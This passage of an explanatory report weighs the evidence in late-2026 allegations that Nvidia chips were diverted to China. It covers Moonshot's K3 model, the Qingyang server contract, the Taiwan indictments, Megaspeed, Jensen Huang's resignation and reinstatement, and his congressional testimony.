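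The Information's account supports Kratsios's claim that Moonshot used Blackwells, but the two accounts probably describe different machines. Kratsios named GB300s, which Nvidia's partners normally sell in racks of 72, whereas ordinary eight-chip Blackwell servers contain B200s or B300s. He also mentioned Thailand, while The Information's sources described data centres belonging to Chinese companies. Either Moonshot had several supplies of Blackwells or someone was using product names loosely.

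Renting a Blackwell chip inside China was legally riskier than renting one from an independent Thai operator. A Blackwell in China had almost certainly arrived without an American licence, so Moonshot's liability would depend partly on what it knew about the chip's history. Moonshot would have struggled to claim ignorance because the ban was widely reported.

### The BIS investigation and the Entity List

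BIS confirmed in the week of Kratsios's post that it was formally investigating whether companies such as Moonshot were accessing advanced American chips. An administration official told The Information that talks about putting Moonshot on the Entity List were "preliminary". The Commerce Department could add Moonshot to the list if BIS concluded that the company had used American chips to improperly train its models on an American lab's models.

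That would combine the two accusations against Moonshot, although BIS can add a company to the Entity List without proving either. In late November it listed the data centre company Megaspeed and six other firms in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand because of a "significant risk" of diversion. BIS did not state in the rule that any diversion had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026).

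Moonshot was not among the seven. News coverage up to early December includes no result from the investigation and no sign that the talks about listing Moonshot went further. A listing would have been hard to miss, because the government publishes additions in the Federal Register and Moonshot was preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong early in 2027. The investigation is harder to follow because BIS can close a case without announcing it or keep one open for years.

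Moonshot's absence from the US blacklist is weak evidence that it did nothing wrong. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported in June that a panel of several government departments had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the list. The administration held back to avoid friction with Beijing. It could have left Moonshot off for the same reason, whatever its investigators found.

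Listing Moonshot would mostly affect its access to other goods, because it already could not buy Blackwells without a licence that BIS was expected to refuse. The seven companies added in November need a licence for everything covered by the export regulations, and BIS refuses these licences by default. If Moonshot were listed on the same terms, it would lose its lawful route to buying H20s and H200s, which it could use to serve customers.

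### The licence rule for Thailand

Since 19 November 2026, companies have needed an individual American licence to ship high-end Nvidia and AMD processors to Thailand, according to Thailand Business News' *Nvidia Scandal Highlights Geopolitical Battle Over AI and Chip Exports* (2026). This requirement is probably part of the wider November rules covering Thailand and four other countries.

To get an individual licence, the exporter has to tell BIS who is buying the chips and what they are for. BIS decides on that sale before the chips leave, and can refuse a buyer it does not trust or attach conditions. Previously, a Thai company without a Chinese parent could generally receive Blackwells without this review. If the licence requirement did not also cover AMD's processors, a data centre could switch to them and rent them to the same customers.

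The requirement applies to shipments, so it does not by itself stop Moonshot from renting machines already in Thailand. It also cannot make an earlier rental illegal.

The rule also does not confirm what Kratsios wrote. The government had other reasons to worry about Thailand, including companies such as Megaspeed, whose Thai arm BIS put on the Entity List a few days later. A government might also impose a country-wide requirement because it suspects chips are passing through a country but cannot identify every company involved.

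### The Qingyang documents

On 10 November Bloomberg reported on documents describing an August 2026 contract for Moonshot to rent 32 Supermicro servers with Nvidia B300 chips. The servers were in Qingyang, a city in western China that Beijing has made one of its national computing hubs. Unlike the earlier accounts, the documents gave a location, a price and a number of machines.

Stan's summary of the Bloomberg report gives the rent as 432 million yuan ($64.8 million), or 13.5 million yuan (about $2 million) per server. A standard B300 server holds eight processors, so the contract covered 256 chips at about $253,000 each. Bloomberg put the price at roughly 350% above the American rate, which implies the same rental would have cost about $450,000 per server in the United States.

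The servers' owner, a Beijing company called Lingmeixin, describes itself on its website as a distributor of DJI drones. It bought them from a drinks company that dealt mostly in alcohol, such as the spirit Maotai, and had only recently moved into AI. The documents do not show where the drinks company got the servers. Lingmeixin borrowed 200 million yuan (about $30 million) from Beijing Zhongguancun Bank to pay for them, and offered the servers and the Moonshot contract as security.

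Moonshot disputed the documents, saying it had no business relationship with the servers' owner and had neither taken part in the financing nor approved it. Nvidia said the firms involved were not its customers and did not receive its support. Supermicro said it did no business with them and followed all American export rules. Bloomberg could not establish whether anyone had obtained an export licence.

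#### Whether the documents are reliable

The loan comes to about $940,000 for each of the 32 servers, close to the $1 million that a B300 server reportedly fetched on China's grey market earlier in the year. A lender would normally want to confirm that such expensive collateral existed. Neither Nvidia nor Supermicro denied that the servers were in Qingyang, and both replies are compatible with a sale through middlemen unknown to either company.

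The evidence that Moonshot was the tenant is weaker. Lingmeixin had an obvious reason to name Moonshot, since a contract with one of China's best-known AI companies would make the loan look safer. The rent is also strangely high, about twice the grey-market price of the machines. It might include electricity, repairs and compensation for the legal risk, or Lingmeixin might have inflated it to impress the bank.

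Moonshot's denial could be true even if it used the servers, because it could have rented them through an intermediary and had no business relationship with their owner. In the reply that Stan reported, Moonshot did not say that it had never used B300s. Its name disappeared from the records after Bloomberg asked for comment, which could have been a correction or an attempt to hide accurate information.

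The documents are therefore fairly good evidence that somebody had 256 B300s in Qingyang, but only moderate evidence that Moonshot rented them. If the chips were there, someone almost certainly broke American export rules to get them to China, whoever rented them.

#### What 256 chips could do

The contract came after K3's release in July, so it cannot show which chips Moonshot used to train the model. It cannot confirm Kratsios's post either, because he was describing GB300s that Moonshot had already obtained, and the documents concern a later rental of B300s.

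The servers were also too few to train a model of K3's size from scratch. On the assumptions used above, 256 chips as fast as GB300s would take about two and a half years to process 15.5 trillion tokens. Moonshot could have used the servers for experiments, for the later stages of training or as a small part of a larger cluster.

The 32 servers would have been very useful for running K3 for customers. Chen, Choudhari and colleagues (2026) found in *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* that K3 fits on a single B300 server but not on a B200 server, which has less memory. Thirty-two B300 servers could therefore run 32 copies of the model. Moonshot had stopped taking new subscriptions in July because it lacked computing capacity, so an expensive rental in August would make commercial sense even if the rental had nothing to do with training.

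### Where each claim stood in early December 2026

| Claim | Source | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot acquired GB300 servers | Kratsios | None published with his post | Unconfirmed |
| Moonshot used GB300s in Thailand | Kratsios | None published with his post | Unconfirmed; lawful in July if Moonshot rented from an independent owner |
| Moonshot trained K3 on Blackwells held by two Chinese companies | The Information, as summarised by Tom's Hardware | Unnamed people | Plausible but unconfirmed |
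| Moonshot used H20s for testing | Moonshot's model card | Moonshot's own footnotes | Confirmed by Moonshot; does not show what it trained K3 on |
| BIS was investigating access to chips by companies such as Moonshot | The Information | BIS spokesperson | Confirmed in July; no result reported |
| Officials discussed adding Moonshot to the Entity List | The Information | Unnamed administration official | Preliminary in July; Moonshot not among the seven firms added in late November |
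| Moonshot agreed to rent 256 B300s in Qingyang | Bloomberg, as summarised by Stan | Financing documents | Disputed by Moonshot |

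## The Taiwan and Megaspeed cases, and Huang's resignation and return

Nvidia told Bloomberg that the firms in the Qingyang documents were not its customers. It had much closer ties to two other cases. In Taiwan, prosecutors charged an Nvidia manager over servers that went to China. In Singapore, the company under suspicion was Megaspeed, an official Nvidia partner whose hardware Nvidia said it had checked. Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive led Nvidia's board to open an inquiry, and Huang resigned in November 2026. The board reinstated him 11 days later.

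### The 130 servers in Taiwan

On 24 August 2026 prosecutors in Keelung, a port in northern Taiwan, indicted nine people over the illegal export to China of Supermicro servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. Prosecutors said 74 servers had reached China. Of these, 50 went through Indonesia, 16 went directly and eight went through Japan and Hong Kong, according to the Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). The authorities seized another 56 at Taiwan's border, The Korea Times (2026) reported. At eight processors per server, about 590 B300s reached China and about 450 were seized.

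The investigation had probably begun by the spring. In May the same prosecutors' office sent coast guard officers to search 12 homes and offices. The officers seized 50 AI servers, several luxury cars and NT$9 million, and prosecutors asked to detain three suspects, according to Focus Taiwan's *Three detained over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips to Hong Kong* (2026). The OECD's *Nvidia Employee Detained in Taiwan for Illegal Export of AI Chips* (2026) recorded that the authorities detained an Nvidia employee in July. Prosecutors identified the employee, a manager, only by the surname Chang. The Next Web's *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager over chips shipped to China* (2026) described the case as the first known criminal case against an Nvidia employee over AI chip smuggling.

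The other defendants included two people from Supermicro and one each from the Taiwanese companies Albatron Technology and Chief Telecom. Eight of the nine faced charges of breach of trust and document forgery, and three also faced embezzlement charges. Prosecutors wanted the maximum sentence of five years for Chang and three others.

At China's grey-market prices, the 74 servers could have sold for roughly $35 million more than they cost, before the smugglers paid for transport and middlemen.

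#### How the order got through Nvidia's checks

According to the prosecutors' document, Nvidia had to review any sale of high-end AI servers strictly, and staff had to visit any customer buying more than eight. This order was for 130 servers. Prosecutors called Chang the "key figure" responsible for "authorizing the release of the B300 GPUs". They say Chang helped to win Nvidia's approval for a buyer that lacked the data centre space for the servers, and hid that the payment came from a Chinese entity (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia pressed Taiwan officials over its indicted manager*).

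Some of the defendants allegedly created fake websites and supplied false information to get around the export restrictions, according to the Associated Press.

The prosecutors did not accuse Nvidia of smuggling. Breach of trust is a crime against the person or company whose affairs the defendant was supposed to manage, so under this charge employers are more victims than accomplices. Taipei Times (2026) reports that prosecutors also said the defendants had colluded with one another and were "fully aware" of the "rigorous internal control procedures" at Nvidia and Supermicro.

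#### Nvidia's defence of its manager

Nvidia's first response was neutral. In August a spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company would work with the Taiwanese authorities to help them resolve the allegations quickly. Supermicro described its accused staff as former employees and said its cooperation with the authorities had led to the arrests.

By November Nvidia was openly defending Chang. It told Bloomberg that it had investigated thoroughly and "found no indication that our employee knew of the alleged diversion effort". It attributed the alleged effort to employees at other companies. In the statement, Nvidia did not dispute that 74 servers had reached China.

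Nvidia and the prosecutors had different evidence about what Chang knew. Nvidia could read its own emails and order records. The prosecutors could question the other defendants and trace the payment, and they had probably obtained useful phones and account books in the May raids. Nvidia has not published its findings. In mid-November, Chang still faced up to five years in prison.

If the servers went where prosecutors say, Nvidia's checks did not stop the sale whether or not Chang knew, so Chang's knowledge matters less to anyone deciding whether to trust those checks. If Chang knew, one manager could push a false order through from the inside. If Chang did not know, outsiders misled everyone at Nvidia who handled a very large order into believing the buyer had room for the machines. A B300 server draws about 14 kilowatts, so 130 of them need nearly two megawatts of power, plus cooling. An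 inspector should be able to tell whether a building has that.

Nvidia also took its objections to Taiwanese political officials. Bloomberg's sources said Nvidia's representatives disputed the charges and objected to any investigation of Chang. The officials answered that they had no control over the matter. Nvidia asked TSMC, its main manufacturer, for advice, and TSMC declined to get involved.

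Nvidia said it had dealt with the authorities as any company would, to provide information they had asked for and to look after its employee. A spokesperson for the Keelung prosecutors told Bloomberg that the office did not know about Nvidia's contacts with the government. A company can properly defend an employee it believes to be innocent, but it should do so with the prosecutors or in court, because politicians should not decide who faces trial. Constantin notes that Nvidia had no director of government relations in Taiwan, which may explain some of the clumsiness.

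### Megaspeed and the checks Nvidia said it had made

Megaspeed was a much larger customer, as the billions of dollars of Malaysian imports in Culper Research's report indicate. In 2025 the company faced accusations that it had illegally shipped advanced Nvidia chips to China. It said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" of such exports, and repeated in November 2026 that it took American export law "extremely seriously" (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's CEO*).

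Singapore investigated Megaspeed in 2025. The authorities questioned Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive who is not related to Jensen Huang, and took her passport. They concluded there was not enough evidence that she had committed a crime, but they suspected that she had given "inaccurate information" to play down her role at the company, and barred her from returning to Singapore. These findings about her do not establish where Megaspeed's chips went.

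Nvidia repeatedly said it had looked into the matter. The table compares its statements with other evidence, mostly from Bloomberg, as summarised in *Nvidia says it cut off Megaspeed in 2025* (Stanciuc, 2026).

| Date | Nvidia's account | Evidence that complicates it |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | It banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed, as a spokesperson described it in 2026 | Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300s in November 2025 |
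| Mid-November 2025 | Its inventory checks had found everything where it should be | Its count of chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners was 50,000 short |
| Mid-November 2025 | It had asked Washington whether it had to cut off Megaspeed, and Washington had said no | By its later account, it had already stopped selling five months earlier |
| December 2025 | It had checked more warehouses, which held the missing hardware | It did not say how many chips it had found there |
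| About August 2026 | It had stopped doing business with Megaspeed because of bad publicity about Alice Huang | Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia Cloud Partner in November 2026 |

Nvidia also told Washington that it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Megaspeed might have rented space from them under another company's name, or moved its machines before the operators answered. Nvidia declined to comment to Bloomberg on the discrepancy. The discrepancy is harder to excuse than a vague remark to a journalist, because Nvidia had given the list of operators to the government.

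#### The ban and the 17,544 chips

Megaspeed imported GB300s with a declared value of about $787 million in November 2025, or $45,000 per processor, according to Malaysian trade records. Huang said the following month that a rack cost $3 million, which is about $42,000 for each of its 72 processors. The declared value is therefore about right for complete systems, and the imports would have made up roughly 244 racks.

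An Nvidia spokesperson said the Commerce Department had allowed the company to send parts and replacement components to Megaspeed after the ban. Those shipments cannot plausibly account for $787 million of hardware in a single month, but several other explanations are possible.

- **Sales by partners.** Nvidia sells mostly through other companies, and a ban on its own deliveries might not have stopped a server maker from supplying Megaspeed. If so, the ban had a very large hole in it.
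- **Earlier orders.** Megaspeed could have ordered the machines before June. But customers only began to receive GB300 systems around July 2025, so the delivery would still have taken place after Nvidia had supposedly banned all shipments.
- **A transfer.** An import record shows that goods crossed a border. Megaspeed might have bought the systems elsewhere and then moved them to Malaysia, though for the same reason it is unlikely to have received many of them before the ban.
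- **No effective ban.** Nvidia may have decided to stop selling without telling its partners or enforcing the decision.

The first explanation best fits how Nvidia does business and the 50,000-chip gap in its count of sales through partners. Under all four explanations, Nvidia's statement that it had banned sales would give the US government little assurance that Megaspeed had stopped receiving the chips.

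The timing of Nvidia's statements is also odd. When Bloomberg was asking about Megaspeed in November 2025, Nvidia's most reassuring answer would have been that sales had ended in June. Instead, Nvidia said that the government had not required it to cut Megaspeed off. A company might stop supplying a customer voluntarily and then ask whether the law required it, but that would not explain why Nvidia didn't tell Bloomberg that sales had ended. Nvidia's lawyer later said the company ended the business because of bad publicity, which does not suggest that an inspection had uncovered a problem.

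None of this proves that the 17,544 chips went to China. In 2025, a buyer without a Chinese parent company could lawfully import them into Malaysia. If Megaspeed owned the machines and kept them there, the imports broke Nvidia's stated policy but not necessarily American law. Renting them to Chinese customers would generally have been legal too.

#### The 50,000 missing from the count

Nvidia's assurance in mid-November 2025 that everything was in its place depended on the accuracy of its sales records. An inventory check compares the machines in a building with a list, so if the list is incomplete, inspectors can find every item on it and still miss thousands of chips.

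Nvidia gave US officials a count of the chips it had sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners, and Bloomberg found that count was 50,000 too low. The mix of products is unclear, so the 50,000 chips would be worth between about $1.2 billion, at the H100 price of $23,500 in Anthropic's submission, and about $2.3 billion, at the $45,000 declared for the GB300s.

The 50,000 chips in the gap may all have been in Malaysian data centres, and Nvidia may not have known who its partners' customers were. But officials who used Nvidia's figure to look for diversion would have started from the wrong total. If the mistake was honest, Nvidia knew much less about a prominent partner's purchases than its public statements implied.

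It also affects how much weight to give the company's wider claim, quoted by Culper Research, that it had sampled data centres around the world and found no diversion. Inspectors who check a sample can only find what is missing from the sites and lists they use. In the Taiwan case, prosecutors say the sale went through even though the buyer had no suitable site.

### Nvidia's calls and the American investigation

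In late summer 2025 Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, called Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, and asked whether BIS had a role in Singapore's detention of Alice Huang. About a year later, according to a person familiar with the conversation, Teter told a White House official that she was "not as important" in Megaspeed as she claimed.

Singapore suspected almost the opposite, that she had made her role sound smaller than it was. Both could be true if she told different people different things. Constantin calls her Megaspeed's founder, which fits Singapore's suspicion better.

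A supplier can legitimately ask a regulator about a customer under investigation, since it needs to know whether it can keep selling. Asking about the detention of one of the customer's executives is more unusual, particularly if Nvidia had already banned sales to the company. The US probe of Megaspeed was on hold at some point after the call. This does not show that Teter caused the pause, and the administration had other reasons to go slowly on China that year, including its trade talks with Beijing.

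Voltgrid News reported in *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026) that Megaspeed was again, or still, under American investigation by late November 2026. BIS also put Megaspeed on the Entity List that month. The listing applied to server makers as well as to Nvidia, so it had a practical effect that Nvidia's ban apparently did not. No American court had found that Megaspeed smuggled chips.

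### The rack in Shanghai

On 27 November 2026 Bloomberg reported that Chinese loan filings listed a GB300 rack at a data centre in Shanghai tied to Megaspeed and Alice Huang. Bloomberg used a public warranty database to trace a serial number in the filings to Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker. It had no evidence that Megaspeed had shipped Nvidia equipment to the site.

Three days later Gigabyte said the rack was a sample. A spokesperson, Vincent Liu, said the company had sent it to a Malaysian customer in late 2025 with the required export licence and had fully complied with the rules. Voltgrid News notes that Gigabyte has not published the licence or explained how the rack got from Malaysia to Shanghai.

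If Gigabyte is right, it did nothing wrong, but someone else very probably did, because a licence to send a rack to Malaysia does not cover sending it on to China. Gigabyte's explanation makes diversion more likely, since the company confirms that a rack with that serial number existed and says its lawful destination was outside China.

The main remaining doubt is whether the rack was in Shanghai, since a borrower could copy a genuine serial number into a loan application. The reported size of the loan is another reason for caution. A company called Shanghai Shuoyao pledged the rack for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million), more than four times the price Huang had quoted for one. Either the bank accepted other security as well, or the figure, which appears in only one secondary report, is wrong. The loan against the 32 servers in Qingyang was much closer to their market value.

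If the filings are accurate, the rack reached China despite weighing more than 1.5 metric tons. Huang argued in December 2025 that such systems were too heavy to smuggle, and Gigabyte says it shipped this one to Malaysia at about that time. Huang said a smuggler would need a football field of racks, and this was only one. The weight may have made the rack easier to trace, because a lender wanted an identifiable machine as security.

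#### Whether any of these chips trained K3

Nothing in the two cases links the machines to Moonshot, although the Shanghai rack is the same product that Kratsios accused the company of acquiring. Either set of machines would also have been slow to train K3 alone. On the assumptions used earlier, the lower estimate of K3's training needs is 224,000 days of work for one GB300. A single rack of 72 would take more than eight years, and the roughly 590 B300s in the Taiwan case, which are similar in speed, would take just over a year. Either could have been part of a larger cluster.

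Megaspeed imported 17,544 GB300s, at least three and a half times as many as the estimate for K3 requires, about eight months before Moonshot released the model. Kratsios also said that Moonshot had used GB300s in Thailand, where Megaspeed had a subsidiary. But the trade records show the chips entering Malaysia and do not identify who used them. Megaspeed could have supplied computing power to other companies, and Moonshot could have rented GB300s in Thailand from someone else. The imports make Kratsios's claim easier to believe only because they show that large numbers of these chips were in the region.

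### The relationship and the board's inquiry

In October 2026 The New York Times reported that American intelligence agencies had discovered a close relationship between Jensen Huang and Alice Huang, and had determined that she was passing information to Beijing. China's foreign ministry called the spying allegations "unsubstantiated" and a smear. The agencies have not published their evidence. In early November, after reports that the relationship was an affair, Jensen Huang apologised to Nvidia's staff for being unfaithful but did not name anyone.

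The relationship created a conflict of interest even if the intelligence agencies were wrong about Alice Huang. Nvidia had to decide whether to keep supplying Megaspeed, how thoroughly to inspect it and how to describe it to the US government. Its chief executive had a personal reason to want those decisions to favor Megaspeed. He may have stayed out of them, or Nvidia's staff may have made them without knowing about the relationship. To find out, an investigator would need to establish who approved Megaspeed's orders, who chose the inspection sites and who asked Teter to call Kessler.

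If the agencies were right, there was also a security risk, because Huang knew Nvidia's product plans and talked regularly with the president about chip exports. CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in wake of affair* (2026) reports that Trump said the FBI was examining the personal and business ties between the two.

On 8 November Nvidia announced an independent investigation in response to reporting that Huang had been "the target of a foreign intelligence effort". A committee of independent directors would oversee it with help from outside lawyers. The board said it had "no reason to believe" anyone had compromised national security or Nvidia's secrets, and that it had confidence in Huang. Two days later, according to Nvidia, the independent directors hired Joon H. Kim, a former acting US attorney in New York, and the law firm Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz.

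The board gave its opinion on the question under investigation before the inquiry began. Its statement was about secrets, which a company can protect even while a customer sends its chips to China. The inquiry was to examine "all available information", which could include Megaspeed's orders, but Nvidia did not say that the inquiry would cover them.

### The resignation

Nvidia announced on 12 November that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and director, effective immediately. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive and kept her existing job. The board appointed Harvey Jones as its first chair and began looking inside and outside the company for a permanent successor.

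The announcement gave no reason for the resignation and did not mention chips or China. According to Grantham-Philips, pressure on Huang had increased the evening before, when news organisations reported a separate relationship with an executive who worked directly under him. The relationship was a serious matter for the board but had no reported connection with Megaspeed. The resignation is therefore poor evidence that Nvidia had found anything wrong with its exports.

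On 17 November Nvidia set up a permanent board committee on national security and export controls. Suzanne Nora Johnson chairs it, and the other members are directors Stephen Neal and John Dabiri. It must meet at least four times a year, and the company's national security and trade compliance teams report directly to it as well as to the chief executive. That could matter in a case like Megaspeed's, because compliance staff who doubted an important customer could raise their concerns with directors without going through the chief executive.

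### The reinstatement

Huang offered to come back within days, but the board turned him down. Nolan's *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (2026) quotes Jones as saying that the board "does not intend" to bring Huang back. On Sunday 22 November, Trump publicly called for Huang's return. The next day, Nvidia announced that the board had voted unanimously to restore Huang to all three positions, effective immediately.

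Under the terms in Nvidia's statement, Jones stayed as chair and Kress became chief financial officer again. The committee's investigation would "proceed to conclusion" with Huang's cooperation. Nvidia would also recruit a chief compliance officer, a new post reporting to a board committee. The statement did not restrict Huang's role in decisions about Megaspeed or China.

After a series of meetings, the board said it was satisfied with Huang's "candor and ability to lead" and confident that his return posed no national security risk, because of "input from senior levels of the United States government". It was reasonable to ask the government, since directors cannot check classified intelligence themselves, but the president whose administration answered was campaigning for Huang's return. Trump said afterwards, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do" (Huamani and Madhani, 2026,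 *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*).

Trump said the attorney general had confirmed that officials had no evidence that Huang had broken the law. This is stronger than any statement from Nvidia's board, because it came from the part of the government that prosecutes export crimes. But it covers only Huang, not Nvidia's other staff, its partners or Megaspeed.

In the same post, Trump urged Nvidia to continue its "thorough internal investigation" of whether it had complied with export controls, as Orton (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*. Nvidia's own statements from that month instead describe an inquiry into a foreign intelligence effort aimed at Huang and a separate committee to supervise future compliance. They do not commit anyone to explaining how Megaspeed came to import 17,544 GB300s during a ban, or why Nvidia's count was 50,000 short.

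The investigation also became more awkward for the directors, because they had already told shareholders that they had "every confidence" in Huang, and an unfavourable report would reflect badly on their own decision too. Outside investigators did not face that pressure. Chuck Schumer, who leads the Democrats in the Senate, promised to investigate any wrongdoing by the administration, Huang or other Nvidia executives, and three House committees had arranged to interview Huang the following week.

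## December 2026: Huang's testimony to Congress

In the first week of December 2026, soon after Nvidia reinstated him, Huang told Congress under oath that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips. He had not accepted this before. He gave no figures and named no smugglers, and he said Nvidia had reached no conclusions about Blackwell chips in China.

On 1 December, Huang spent about 11 hours in a closed interview with the leaders of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the House China committee. On 3 December, he answered questions for three hours at a public hearing of the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export control legislation.

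### How far the admission went

Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said after the House interview that Huang had accepted under oath that some of Nvidia's chips "had been diverted to China", and contrasted this with Huang's earlier denials, Gioino reported.

The committee's Republicans described the same interview more cautiously. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), Huang said he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny it. When members repeatedly asked whether he stood by his earlier remarks, he would not answer and pointed to Nvidia's "strong" compliance procedures.

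In the Senate, Huang went further than declining to deny a report. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, asked whether he believed that Megaspeed or anyone else was smuggling chips. Huang replied that he regretfully did believe "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He didn't name China in that sentence, but Scott had just been talking about diversion to China, so Huang fairly clearly meant smuggling to China. Huang's public answer supports Meeks's version.

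In his answer, Huang stated a belief and did not describe anything Nvidia itself had found. He also placed the problem outside the company, explaining that Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which sell finished machines to data centres and cloud companies. *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony U.S. Senate Committee on Banking*, from the newsletter Decoding Fox News (2026), quotes him as saying, "Along the path there are sources of leakages." This could describe anything from the few hundred processors in the Taiwan case to the tens of thousands in the Supermicro charges.

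Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, told Huang that reporting had shown Blackwells reaching China. Huang promised to look into it with law enforcement, but said, "I don't think we have any conclusions we can make." So he accepted that smuggling happens, but none of the reports about Nvidia's most restricted products.

Huang said, "I made statements that were truthful" (Bell, 2026, *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*). If he meant to include his May 2025 claim that there was no evidence of diversion, he was wrong, though he may have believed that claim at the time.

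### What Huang maintained about Megaspeed

Huang's position on Megaspeed also shifted between the two appearances, though less noticeably.

| Subject | Prepared statement to the House, 1 December | Written statement to the Senate, 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed | It "did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge" | "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China" |
| Nvidia's customers | Nvidia sold no restricted chips to anyone it believed was diverting them | The same |
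| Nvidia's compliance | He believed Nvidia had complied with all export control laws | No equivalent sentence |

On Tuesday Huang said what he currently knew about Megaspeed, but in Thursday's *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) he said what he used to believe. He added that recent news reports had raised further questions and that he wanted "to get to the bottom of this". Scott noticed the past tense and suggested that Huang now had doubts.

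Bloomberg had reported on the Shanghai rack on 27 November, before both appearances, so that story alone does not explain the new wording. Huang's lawyers may simply have wanted a safer sentence. The missing claim about compliance probably matters less, because Nvidia said after the hearing that Huang had "made clear" the company's compliance with the law.

#### The site visits

Huang's main evidence in Megaspeed's favour was Nvidia's own inspections. He told Van Hollen that Nvidia had visited Megaspeed's sites, compared the machines in each data centre with "what we shipped", and found nothing to support the smuggling claims. He had said much the same to the House, according to NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026).

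Senators reminded Huang that in October he had claimed to have counted all of Megaspeed's chips. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, called the claim a lie "unless he counted with his eyes closed".

Van Hollen then asked whether Nvidia had also checked Megaspeed's affiliates. "We are learning about the affiliates through media reports, just as you are," Huang said, in the transcript published by Decoding Fox News. He said Nvidia did not yet know who all of them were, or whether some of the reported ones existed.

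This answer undermines the October claim more than Warren's accusation does. Nvidia could not have counted every chip if it did not know which companies might be holding them. A comparison with what Nvidia "shipped" may also leave out machines that Megaspeed bought from server makers, a category in which Nvidia had already undercounted by 50,000 chips.

#### Who owned Megaspeed, and why Nvidia stopped selling

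Huang told the House that he had learned only after the fact that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in 2025, and that he did not know why. Two days later, when Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, asked about the ban, Huang said it was "not because of ownership", since he recalled Megaspeed as a Singaporean company with a Singaporean owner.

Megaspeed's ownership matters because selling the chips to a company with a Chinese parent requires a licence. If a Chinese company ultimately controlled Megaspeed, unlicensed sales to it were illegal even if every chip stayed in Malaysia. Van Hollen called Megaspeed an offshoot of a Chinese gaming company, which is a reason to examine its ownership but does not establish who controlled it when it bought the chips.

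Huang also said that Nvidia's business team had managed the relationship with Megaspeed throughout. Van Hollen cited a report in The Information that Alice Huang had told colleagues and customers she could always get chips because of her connections at Nvidia. Jensen Huang dismissed this as boasting.

But Huang acknowledged that she had called him while the Singaporean authorities were holding her, wondering why they had not let her go after she answered their questions. In late summer 2025, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had called BIS to ask about the same detention. The two calls suggest that Huang was not entirely separate from the company's dealings with Megaspeed. They do not show that he told Teter to call BIS, but they give investigators an obvious reason to ask whether he did.

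### "Willful blindness"

The House committees published the 253-page transcript of Huang's interview on 4 December. Brian Mast and John Moolenaar, the Republicans who chair the committees, said it showed "a willful blindness to his role in our national security" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang transcript shows ‘a willful blindness’, House chairs say*). By the committees' count, Huang said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, or roughly one such answer every two and a half minutes. At one point someone asked whether he had a memory disorder.

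The total tells us little, because it gives a forgotten date the same weight as a forgotten warning. The subjects are more revealing. According to the Republicans' summary, Huang did not know or could not recall:

- how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, or how much revenue they brought in
- whether Megaspeed had any subsidiaries
- what checks Nvidia had made on Megaspeed or Alice Huang
- why Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed

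The summary is a little unfair about the revenue. Stanciuc reports that Huang put sales to Megaspeed at "a few billion dollars", which is at least the right order of magnitude, since trade records show $4.6 billion of imports. Those sales were a small part of Nvidia's revenue, and few chief executives could list the subsidiaries of a customer that size. But Megaspeed had been in the news for more than a year, and the Republicans pointed out that Huang had had 27 days to prepare.

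Huang also said he was unaware that China's military used Nvidia's chips or that Chinese intelligence was interested in his technology. In his Senate statement he said he had been devoted to engineering and "did not see clearly enough, until recently, NVIDIA's place in geopolitics". This is hard to reconcile with the years he spent telling presidents and senators which chips the United States could safely sell to China, because those arguments depended on a view of how China would use them.

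#### Belief and knowledge in export law

The phrase "willful blindness" also has a legal meaning, although Mast and Moolenaar were criticising Huang's attitude and had not established an offence. Under the export regulations, a company can "know" something by being aware of a high probability that it is true, and investigators may infer that awareness from a "willful avoidance of facts".

Huang said only that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer "it believed was diverting" them. A seller that strongly suspected diversion but chose not to investigate could truthfully say this, and the law might still hold it responsible. To test Huang's assurance, investigators would need to know what warnings Nvidia's staff received and what they did next.

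Huang repeatedly told the House that Teter was responsible for export compliance, customer checks and contact with the government. The committees questioned Teter under oath the next day. They published that transcript too, on 7 December, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026). It may contain the missing details, since Teter handled many of the relevant conversations himself.

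NPR reports that Huang said he routinely deleted his messages but could not recall whether he had deleted those with Trump. Scott demanded that Nvidia preserve all its documents and correspondence on the matter.

#### The reaction in the Senate

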